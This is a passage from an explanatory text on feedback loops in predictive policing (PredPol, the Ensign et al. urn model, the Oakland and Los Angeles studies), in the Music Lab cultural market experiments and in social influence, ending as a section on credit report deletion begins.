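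Residents report burglaries and stolen cars wherever they happen, but officers discover drug possession mostly where they are already patrolling. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call these two types reported and discovered incidents. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the patrol, so the strength of the feedback depends largely on their share of the police data.

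### PredPol's forecast, term by term

PredPol adapted its model from seismology, where one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting, or a Hawkes process, after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who studied it in 1971. The rationale for crime is that burglars return to areas they know and gang violence leads to retaliation. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a version that divides a city into boxes 150 metres square. For box n at time t, the expected number of incidents per day is:

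λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate. The sum runs over the box's past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by θω, and this increase then decays at rate ω. Added up over time, the increase comes to θ, the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers.

In a box with a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day (about seven a year), θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a burglary raises the forecast by 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05. Half of that increase is gone after a week and 94 percent after four weeks. If θ is below 1, every chain of triggered incidents eventually dies out, and the box's average rate settles at μ/(1 − θ), here 0.029 a day, whatever happened early on.

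A Hawkes process with fixed settings is therefore not path-dependent. It is even Markov if the state is the current forecast, because the remaining boosts from all past incidents add up to one number. But PredPol re-estimated its settings every day at 4 a.m. from the previous 365 days of records. It divided each incident between background and aftershock in proportion to the two parts of the forecast at the time of the incident. For example, an incident that occurred when the forecast was 0.05 and the background rate was 0.02 counted as 0.4 of a background incident. The new background rate was the year's total of these fractions divided by 365.

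A box where patrols discover more incidents therefore gets a higher background rate, and the formula cannot separate the effect of more crime from the effect of more patrols. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a journalist's explanation that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while patrols are only in some places.

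The software ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map for officers. The list could change every shift, but in one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the boxes on a given day's map were there again the next day, and 62 percent were there thirty days later.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what PredPol's published algorithm would do with drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a synthetic population with Oakland's demographics and applied rates of drug use from a 2011 national health survey. The estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

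Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. The simulated patrols had no effect on the records, so the disparity came from the pattern already in the records and not from feedback.

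Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation with feedback. Wherever the algorithm sent patrols, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20 percent and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. This widened the gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares. The assumed 20 percent increase also limits the effect of the feedback. If the extra crimes are a fifth of what the police would have recorded anyway, a square's record can never exceed 1.2 times its original level. That is enough to keep a square on the list ahead of another with up to 20 percent more crime, but it could not produce a 200-fold difference.

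PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests to make its predictions, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. She added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, since discovering extra crimes in targeted places would make even representative data unrepresentative. Her reply is correct, but it applies only if patrols discover extra crimes of the kind the software uses. PredPol's position on drug crime was also less clear than its objection suggests. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites an email in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that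 the software predicted drug crime.

### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues modeled a city as two areas, A and B, with a single police officer. Each day the officer goes to one area, chosen at random with probability equal to that area's share of the incidents recorded so far. If the officer finds a crime there, one incident is added to that area's record. Residents report no crimes in this first version. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

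If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either area, the records behave like a Pólya urn that is updated on only about one visit in ten, so the long-run split of patrols is random. With one recorded incident in each area at the start, every split is equally likely, even though the areas are identical. Chance matters less when the starting records are longer. For their simulations, Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents. If crime in those areas were equal from then on, the old records would still lead to the first area getting about 62 percent of patrols, give or take 1.5 percentage points, when an even split would be correct.

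If the officer instead finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 percent with probability one. A should receive 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6 percent, but in the limit it receives none. This limit is predictable, unlike the split when the rates are equal and the records are short.

### How long the limit takes

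The theorem says nothing about speed, which is easy to work out on average. Let a and b be the numbers of recorded incidents in A and B. The officer visits A with probability a/(a + b), so a grows by 0.10 × a/(a + b) a day on average, and b grows by 0.11 × b/(a + b). Dividing one by the other removes the total:

da/db = (10/11) × (a/b), or da/a = (10/11) × db/b

Integrating both sides gives ln a = (10/11) ln b plus a constant, which is zero if both counts start at 1. So a = b^(10/11), and the imbalance b/a is b^(1/11). For B to have ten times as many recorded incidents as A, b must reach 10¹¹, or 100 billion. At one visit a day, that takes about 2.8 billion years. At a thousand visits a day, it takes 2.8 million years. If both areas start with 50 incidents instead of one, reaching that ratio takes 50 times as long.

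Averages also hide the effect of chance in the early visits. When each area starts with one incident, its later count behaves like steady growth multiplied by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution. The first few discoveries largely determine this factor. With these factors included, A, the area with less crime, is still ahead in about 35 percent of runs after 1,000 recorded incidents and in about 20 percent after two million.

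So within the lifetime of any police department, rates of 10 and 11 percent produce an unpredictable split, much as equal rates do. A forecaster who relied on the theorem would predict that A would receive no patrols, and would be wrong for millions of years. The theorem is far more useful when the rates differ widely, because the limit becomes a usable forecast much sooner. At 10 and 20 percent, b/a is the square root of b, and B has a tenfold lead after about a hundred incidents.

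Deleting old records also affects how quickly patrols concentrate in one area. In their Oakland simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each recorded incident a 1 percent chance of deletion per day, to imitate PredPol's limited window. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100 percent. They report similar results without deletion, but in the averaged equations the first area takes a little over two years to gain a tenfold lead with deletion and about 1,200 years without it. Without deletion, the equations put its share at only about 70 percent after 1,000 days.

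This happens because a record that never expires keeps growing, so each new incident shifts the patrols less. With deletion, the total settles at around 350 incidents, and each new one keeps shifting the patrols. In the Public Safety Assessment, expiry made the influence of early events fade as long as no outcome was ever certain. In this urn an outcome can become certain, because once an area has no incidents left on record, the officer never goes there again and so never finds any more.

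### Adding residents' reports

Reports from residents prevent that, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Suppose reports have weight w in the data and discoveries have weight 1 − w, and that residents report crime at the true rates of 10 and 11 percent. If x is A's share of patrols, the average daily additions to the record are:

- for A, 0.10 × (1 − w) × x + 0.10 × w
- for B, 0.11 × (1 − w) × (1 − x) + 0.11 × w

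The split stops drifting when A's share of the additions equals x. Ensign and colleagues solve the resulting quadratic equation. In terms of A's true share of crime, s = 10/21, the solution is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where κ is the total weighted rate of reports divided by the weighted difference in discoveries, or 0.21w/(0.01(1 − w)). With equal weights, κ = 21 and x = 11 − √111, which is 46.4 percent. With a weight of 5 percent on reports, κ is about 1.1 and x is 29 percent.

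If reports have any positive weight, the split approaches the same long-run value whatever happens early on, so the system is no longer path-dependent. Franchini gives an equation for how an urn's share changes as the urn grows, which we can use to calculate how quickly the split approaches that value. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the record must become for A's share to move halfway from 50 percent to its long-run value.

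| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols (true share of crime: 47.6%) | Growth in the record needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% | 2.8 times |
| 20% | 43.0% | 8 times |
| 5% | 29.0% | 360 times |
| 1% | 9.0% | 28,000 times |
| 0% | 0% | 118,000 times |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports reduce runaway feedback without eliminating it, but with equal weights the error is just over one percentage point, too small for a police chief to notice. The error becomes serious only when reports are a small part of the data, which is also when the long-run split takes longest to appear. The error also grows with the gap in crime rates. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights give the first area 60 percent of patrols instead of 56.7 percent.

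These results assume that patrols are divided in proportion to the record. PredPol instead used a ranked list, in which a box was either in the top 20 or not. Consider a rule that always sends the officer to the area with more recorded incidents and breaks ties with a coin toss. If only crimes the officer discovers are recorded and both areas start with equal records, the first area to yield a crime receives every later visit. That area has a 47.6 percent chance of being A. Early luck then fixes the outcome permanently within weeks rather than billions of years.

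Residents' reports are a weaker safeguard under this rule. At equal weights, A gains 0.10 a day while the officer visits it and B gains only 0.055, so B will probably never catch up. B reliably overtakes A only if reports have more than 10/11 of the weight. How a department turns forecasts into patrols can therefore matter more than the forecasts.

### Discarding some of what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often the officer visits the area. Suppose the officer makes 90 of every 100 visits to area A and 10 to area B, and finds crime on 10 percent of visits to each. The officer then discovers nine incidents in A and one in B. The correction discards each incident in A with probability 0.9 and each one in B with probability 0.1, which leaves an average of 0.9 incidents in each area.

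In general, the record for A grows at a rate of x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and the record for B at (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so new incidents enter the record in the ratio 10 to 11 however unevenly the officer patrols. A's share of the record therefore settles at the correct 47.6 percent wherever it starts. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people whom a survey was more likely to select. When the data include residents' reports, the correction discards only incidents that officers discovered.

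It also works as a filter on the data that goes into PredPol, with no change to the software. Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland areas, training it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied wildly from run to run. With it, the split was still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value. Some of the noise arises because the method discards data, including 82 percent of the discoveries in the 90-to-10 example.

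The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in each area, that patrols do not deter crime, and that residents everywhere report it at the true rate. Officers who search people more aggressively in one area would therefore still bias the record, and Ensign and colleagues admit that their solution may fail if reports do not track crime. The correction also requires some randomness in where patrols go. Under a strict ranking, the officer always visits the top area, so the filter would discard everything found there, and nobody would discover anything elsewhere, leaving only residents' reports. A department that keeps its ranked list could get the same result more simply by leaving discoveries out of the data.

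### What happened when police used it

In practice, place-based systems mostly use crimes that victims report. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a field trial in Los Angeles to test whether such a system changes who gets arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 and covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map for patrol, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map.

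The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third, Foothill.

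This is reasonable evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with PredPol's did not greatly change the ethnic mix of arrests from one day to the next, but we can learn little from it about feedback. The algorithm and the analysts drew on the same police records, so an incident that officers discovered on an algorithm day could influence both maps the next morning. Even with a strong feedback loop, the two kinds of day could therefore have a similar ethnic mix of arrests. The analysts' maps might also have been biased, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with.

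Isaac objects that many of the arrests were for offences unrelated to burglary or car theft, and that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Both points are fair. He also reanalysed the arrests as rates per 100,000 residents and found a significant increase in arrests of Black people inside the algorithm's boxes. That result is less convincing, because he appears to have applied a test designed for counts to these rates. In Foothill, where 3.4 percent of residents are Black, a few arrests produce a high rate, which is then treated as a large number of arrests. He also did not need to adjust for population, since the trial compared different days in the same divisions, where the residents were the same.

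*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides better evidence on how patrols affect police records. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but did not show them to officers. Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar boxes that they would have seen afterward under the old settings. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased.

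Deterrence and detection push the feedback in opposite directions. When patrols deter burglary, recorded crime falls where they go and the software tends to send them elsewhere, but when they find traffic offences, recorded crime rises and the software tends to send them back. As Jabri concludes, the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software uses. PredPol said it left out traffic citations, and Jabri found that the feedback was stabilising for the serious crimes in its data. Ensign and colleagues' model, in which patrols can only add to the record, fits drug possession much better than burglary.

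Jabri also found that racial disparities in arrests increased. The disparity grew for serious violent crime because fewer white people were arrested, and for traffic incidents probably because more Black people were arrested. So patrols can treat people unequally even if the forecasts are stable.

What officers do on patrol also matters. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, found that officers made very few arrests on these patrols. Akpinar and colleagues put the number at four in 20,000 patrols, which could hardly affect a forecast. They report that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, but they also mention a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, so deterrence is not guaranteed.

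### When residents' reports are biased

Using only residents' reports removes the direct feedback, but many victims never call the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite a national survey in which victims had reported 63 percent of robberies, 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. To study the effect on forecasts, they simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey of about 10,000 people measures victimisation and reporting in each of 19 districts. They generated crimes with a self-exciting model, deleted some to match each district's reporting rate, and fitted a model of the same type to the remaining crimes. Predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where people reported more.

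Differences in reporting rates can skew patrols even without feedback or early luck. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 60 percent of it in one and 40 percent in the other, a system that divides patrols by reports will send 60 percent of patrols to the first area indefinitely. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not help, because it discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, and this system uses only residents' reports.

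It is hard to predict which neighbourhoods will lose out. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people report more crime when they see the police as legitimate, and that poverty reduces people's intention to report, though perhaps only among men. But Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44 percent. Policing can also change reporting. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. If harsh policing reduces calls from a neighbourhood, a system that relies on calls will send fewer patrols there, and victims will get less help.

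Results from one city may not hold in another. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers to areas with high past crime. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer run. In some simulations the bias led to too many patrols in white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

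Lum and Isaac had to simulate PredPol's forecasts because the company did not publish them. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined actual forecasts. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, for example, PredPol directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its low-income population. Crime, differences in reporting and feedback from patrols could each have produced that pattern, and a map of predictions cannot show how much each contributed.

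### After PredPol

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and wound down in 2023, when many of its engineers moved to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors.

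Police continued to use hot-spot mapping after the company was gone. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example. It also warns that the usual inputs to such systems are arrests, with their times and places. Some arrests follow a victim's call, but others follow a stop and search, in which police discover the offence themselves. Those discoveries make the feedback in Ensign and colleagues' model a realistic concern.

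## The Music Lab experiment, in which one market was run eight times

A city has only one history of arrests and patrols, so nobody can observe how its crime maps would look if a few early arrests had gone differently. Similarly, someone who thinks the Harry Potter books owe their success to early luck cannot publish them again to find out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by building a small online music market, Music Lab, and running it eight times in parallel.

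### Eight worlds with the same songs

The market offered 48 songs by bands that participants were very unlikely to know. The researchers sampled bands from about 1,000 paying members of a music-hosting website and dropped any that toured widely or had many visitors to their page. Two music experts recognised none of the chosen bands. Participants came mostly from a website for American teenagers. They could listen to as many songs as they liked and download a song after rating it from one to five stars.

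The website randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people. If the worlds' charts later differed by more than sampling noise, early choices must have influenced later ones.

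This design can separate early luck from lasting differences, which was not possible with the records of risk scores. A song's appeal is the same in all eight worlds, so it cannot explain why the song is a hit in one world and a failure in another.

Salganik and colleagues ran the whole design twice, with 14,341 participants in all. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts were a weak signal. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that participants had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the current most popular song when the songs were in a grid, and almost a 50 percent chance when they were in a column. For a song in the middle of the chart, the chance was about 7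 percent in the grid and about 5 percent in the column.

### How unequal and how unpredictable

A song's success was its market share, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one song out of many has all the downloads. Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the shares are 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent, it is 0.53.

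To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged the result over the 48 songs. A song with 6, 2 and 1 percent of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 4, 5 and 1 points, so its unpredictability would be 3.3 points. Some difference would arise even if nobody influenced anyone. The researchers estimated how much by splitting the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and comparing the halves.

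| | Weak display | Strong display |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability in the worlds, compared with the independent group | Higher (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) |

Every world under the strong display was more unequal than every world under the weak one. Unpredictability was also about 50 percent higher under the strong display, although the evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison between displays is less secure than the comparison within each run, because participants were not randomly assigned to a display. Participants were 36 percent female in the first run and 74 percent female in the second, though Salganik and Watts see no reason to think this difference had a substantial effect.

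### What a song's appeal predicted

Salganik and colleagues used a song's share in the independent group as a measure of its quality. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, because the gap between a moderate success and a huge hit is large.

Salganik and Watts calculated how much this measure of quality would help a record executive predict songs' shares in a world under the strong display. They added up the gaps between predicted and actual shares for all 48 songs. Predicting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent group reduced the error by only 16 percent, to 0.65.

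Part of the remaining error is sampling noise. Each of these worlds recorded about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song. If everyone had chosen independently, samples of that size would still have produced an error of roughly 0.2. Social influence therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the 0.65.

A song's average rank across the eight worlds was much steadier than its rank in a single world. Average ranks under the weak display had a correlation of 0.93 with average ranks under the strong display. A forecaster could predict a song's average performance over many runs well, yet do badly at predicting the one run that happens.

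In a smaller replication with 2,930 older and more international participants, knowing the independent group's choices reduced the error by 38 percent. These participants each listened to about twice as many songs, and Salganik and Watts suspect this kept good songs from being overlooked. Success in one population was almost useless for predicting success in the other. The ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds under the strong display, but came fifth and sixth in the replication's two worlds.

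### How strongly popularity feeds on itself

A simple urn function (the rule that turns an outcome's past share into its chance of happening next) can represent different strengths of feedback. Suppose two equally good songs have a and b downloads, and each one's chance of the next download is proportional to its count raised to a power q. The chance for the first song is then:

aᑫ / (aᑫ + bᑫ)

At q = 1 this is the Pólya urn. The table starts one song at 60 downloads and the other at 40, and shows the average growth of each.

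| q | Leader's chance of the next download | Leader's share after 10,000 downloads | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% | Even split |
| 1 | 60% | 60% on average | Random share |
| 1.1 | 61% | 65% | One song takes all later downloads |
| 2 | 69% | 99% | One song takes all later downloads |

The third column uses the same method as the calculation for the growth of patrol records. On average, a and b grow in the ratio aᑫ to bᑫ, so da/aᑫ = db/bᑫ. At q = 2, integrating both sides shows that 1/b − 1/a stays constant, here at 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. As a grows without limit, 1/a approaches zero and b approaches 120, so the trailing song gets about 80 more downloads and then no more. At q = 1.1, it stops at about four quadrillion. In both cases the leading song eventually gets all new downloads, but at q = 1.1 no real market would get anywhere near that point.

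If a trailing song has one download and its rival has n, the trailing song's chance of getting the next download is about 1/nᑫ. The dividing line is at q = 1 because the sum of these chances over all n is infinite when q is 1 or less, so the trailing song always gets another download eventually. When q is above 1, the sum is finite, and the song may never get another. If both songs start with one download and q = 2, there is a 54 percent chance that whichever song gets the next download also gets every one after it. At q = 1.1, that chance is about 1 in 12,000.

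Franchini notes that the same formula describes Bellina and colleagues' model of a recommender in the simple case of one user and two items. Each click adds a point to an item's rating, and the chance that the user clicks an item next is proportional to its rating raised to the power q, which they call popularity bias. When q is below 1, the clicks even out, but when q is above 1, the user eventually clicks on only one item, even though nothing distinguished the two at the start.

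A platform could counteract this by placing some items at random, regardless of past clicks. Suppose these random placements generate a fraction r of all clicks, divided equally between the two items. The even split is then stable if q(1 − r) is less than 1. Franchini derives this condition for a model of wealth in which equal salaries have the same balancing effect. At q = 2, more than half of all clicks would have to come from random placements to keep the even split stable. If only a fifth of clicks came from them, one item would still end up with about 89 percent of all clicks, and early luck would determine which one.

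Bellina and colleagues' full recommender also compares users with one another, so it cannot be described by one share and one value of q. The method of comparison can change the result. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes work by De Marzo and colleagues in which recommendations based on similar users led people to click on more varied items than they did without a recommender. Matrix factorisation, which predicts a user's preferences from patterns in everyone's ratings, increased polarisation.

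### Turning the chart upside down

Music Lab showed that early choices affect a song's success, but its runs ended after about 700 people per world. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether an undeserved lead lasts by running the market with 12,207 new participants and falsifying the charts. In some worlds, after an initial period, they swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because people downloaded songs they believed others had liked.

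van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the results to see which way the charts were moving. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had given the lead to the song that did worse in the independent group. In every one of these pairs, the false lead shrank. The song that had been most popular before the swap now started at the bottom of a long list, below the fold of the screen. Among the later half of participants, it nevertheless got 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

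The original experiment shows a similar trend. Van de Rijt divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song rankings with those in the independent group. Under the weak display, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Random samples from the independent group reached 0.79 in the later half, so almost no sign of early luck remained. Under the strong display, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 that random samples reached, and in one world it fell. Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete, which fits the weak display better than the strong one.

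These findings are compatible with those of Salganik and colleagues because the two analyses measured different things. Van de Rijt looked at whether better songs end up ranked above worse ones, whereas the 2006 measure compares market shares. The best song could be number one in every world and still have 8 percent of downloads in one and 20 percent in another, a difference that would matter a great deal to the band.

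Popularity can even help correct errors in a chart. Van de Rijt suggests that early participants, faced with 48 unknown songs and no guidance, often missed the best ones. Later participants tried the popular songs first, and those tended to be good. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* compares inferring quality from popularity to choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city, which makes sense if the other diners know more than you do.

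### Why following the crowd is not enough

People in all these experiments were more likely to choose something if others had chosen it, but that alone does not sustain a false lead. To keep a 90 percent share, an option must attract at least 90 percent of the next choices. If it attracts 70 percent, the crowd has influenced people strongly, but the lead still shrinks. On a graph of the urn function, the curve can slope upwards everywhere and still lie below the diagonal.

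In van de Rijt's example, 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B without social influence, but by accident 95 percent of early choices are for A. Suppose each later person's chance of choosing A is halfway between 15 percent and A's current share. This is the past-share rule again, with f(x) = 0.075 + 0.5x, so A's share always ends up at 15 percent. The effect of the early choices fades slowly, though. If 95 of the first 100 people chose A, it loses its overall majority after about 520 choices and still has 23 percent after 10,000.

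Van de Rijt compared popularity with later choices in several earlier experiments. In each row of the table, the popular option was no better than the alternative, and in most rows it was worse.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices | Share of next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of lines, after everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one other person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
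| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller false majority | 64% | 57% |
| Rating a wine tainted with vinegar | 88% | 17% |

All these points lie below the diagonal, but some tell us more than others. When all earlier choosers have picked an option, its share of the next choices cannot exceed 100 percent, so a single dissenter puts the point below the diagonal. The curve might still cross the diagonal lower down. For example, in the market where buyers follow the majority of three earlier purchases nine times in ten, a share of 100 percent cannot last, but a share of 85 percent is stable. The urn-guessing results, at 90 and 64 percent, are therefore better evidence against lock-in than the first row.

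Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment long enough to follow the correction to its end. More than 5,000 people answered up to seven questions with two options each, on subjects such as wallpaper, music and environmental policy. In a control group that couldn't see other people's choices, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option. Another group saw counts that falsely gave this option a lead of about 93 percent. Roughly half of the first 100 people in that group chose it, depending on the question, but the lead disappeared as real choices accumulated, and the option the control group preferred ended up ahead on all seven questions.

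### Giving strangers an early success

Experiments on real platforms are a useful check, because choosing wallpaper for a dollar is not much like launching a business. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes a study in which van de Rijt and three colleagues gave out early successes at random on four sites: the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. On Kickstarter, the researchers chose projects that had received no donations and donated to some of them. According to Gaskell, in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, 70 percent of the projects they helped later attracted other donors, compared with 39 percent of those they didn't.

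Whether a project received an initial donation mattered more than how many it received. Van de Rijt's later paper reports that projects given four donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one. If donations arrived in proportion to past donations, as at q = 1, projects given four would have attracted four times as many as those given one. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant, so the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests weaker reinforcement than in the Pólya urn. The initial donations also made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

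Effects elsewhere were smaller. Reviews on Epinions with four initial positive ratings received 1.19 times as many later ones as reviews with none. On Change.org, the original test of 200 petitions found no significant effect. van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 more closely matched petitions and found that people signed more often as the number of initial signatures rose.

These results are convincing because the winners were chosen at random, but that also makes the experiments unlike ordinary success. National Geographic points out that real early advantages may go to better projects, in which case feedback amplifies small differences in quality.

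### When a false lead does last

Van de Rijt argues that lock-in usually requires something that prevents people from choosing the less popular option. He tested this with another version of the seven questions, in which each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the system recorded A automatically. This time, the initially favoured but inferior option locked in on two of the seven questions.

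Restricted exposure makes a false lead much easier to keep. Let x be A's share of past choices, and g the chance that a person who sees both options picks A. Both predecessors chose A with probability x², and they chose different options with probability 2x(1 − x), so A's chance of being the next recorded choice is x² + 2gx(1 − x). This is greater than x whenever g is above one half. When everyone saw both options, A needed 93 percent of new choices to maintain a 93 percent share, but with restricted exposure it needs only a majority among the few people who have a choice. On the two questions that locked in, 54 and 55 percent of those people chose A, and on the other five, less than half did.

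The sorted list in Music Lab restricted people much less. Everyone could scroll down, and neighbouring positions got similar attention, so a better song could climb one place at a time. A recommender that shows each user only a few items is more like van de Rijt's restricted version, and it can lock in a mediocre item even if its users are little inclined to follow the crowd.

A small advantage for being in first place can also be enough to preserve a lead. Franchini describes a model by Gelastopoulos and colleagues in which an option's chance of being chosen jumps when it gains even a narrow majority. Suppose 45 percent of people would choose A if the two options were tied. If becoming the majority choice raises A's chance by more than 10 percentage points compared with being just behind, more than half of people will choose A once it edges ahead, and its lead may become permanent. A website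 that reserves its most prominent position for the current leader could create such a jump.

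## Credit scores and the legal limits on what they remember

Salganik and Watts falsified the charts in Music Lab to see how much a song's success depended on its recorded popularity. Credit law creates a similar test by requiring credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's debts, to delete true negative entries after a fixed number of years. The deletion improves a borrower's file overnight without any change in the borrower. If lenders or employers then treat that person differently, the old entry was influencing them.

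### What goes into a score, and when it comes out

According to *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017), an American credit report has four parts: the person's loans and cards, with their limits, balances and late payments; public records such as bankruptcies; debts that have gone to collection agencies; and the person's own applications for credit. The most common scores use this information to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. Most of the American studies below use scores that run from 300 to 850, where higher is better. Scoring formulas cannot use race, income, location or age (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025, *Credit Access in the United States*), so the forecast depends entirely on the credit report.

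This creates an obvious feedback loop. People need credit to build a good record, and they need a good record to get credit.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits how long any one failure to pay can remain in the feedback loop. American credit bureaus must delete late payments, defaults and collections after seven years, and some bankruptcies after ten. In Sweden the limit is three years for arrears, which can include unpaid parking tickets and alimony as well as loans. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual limit as six years in Britain and Canada and fifteen in Brazil.

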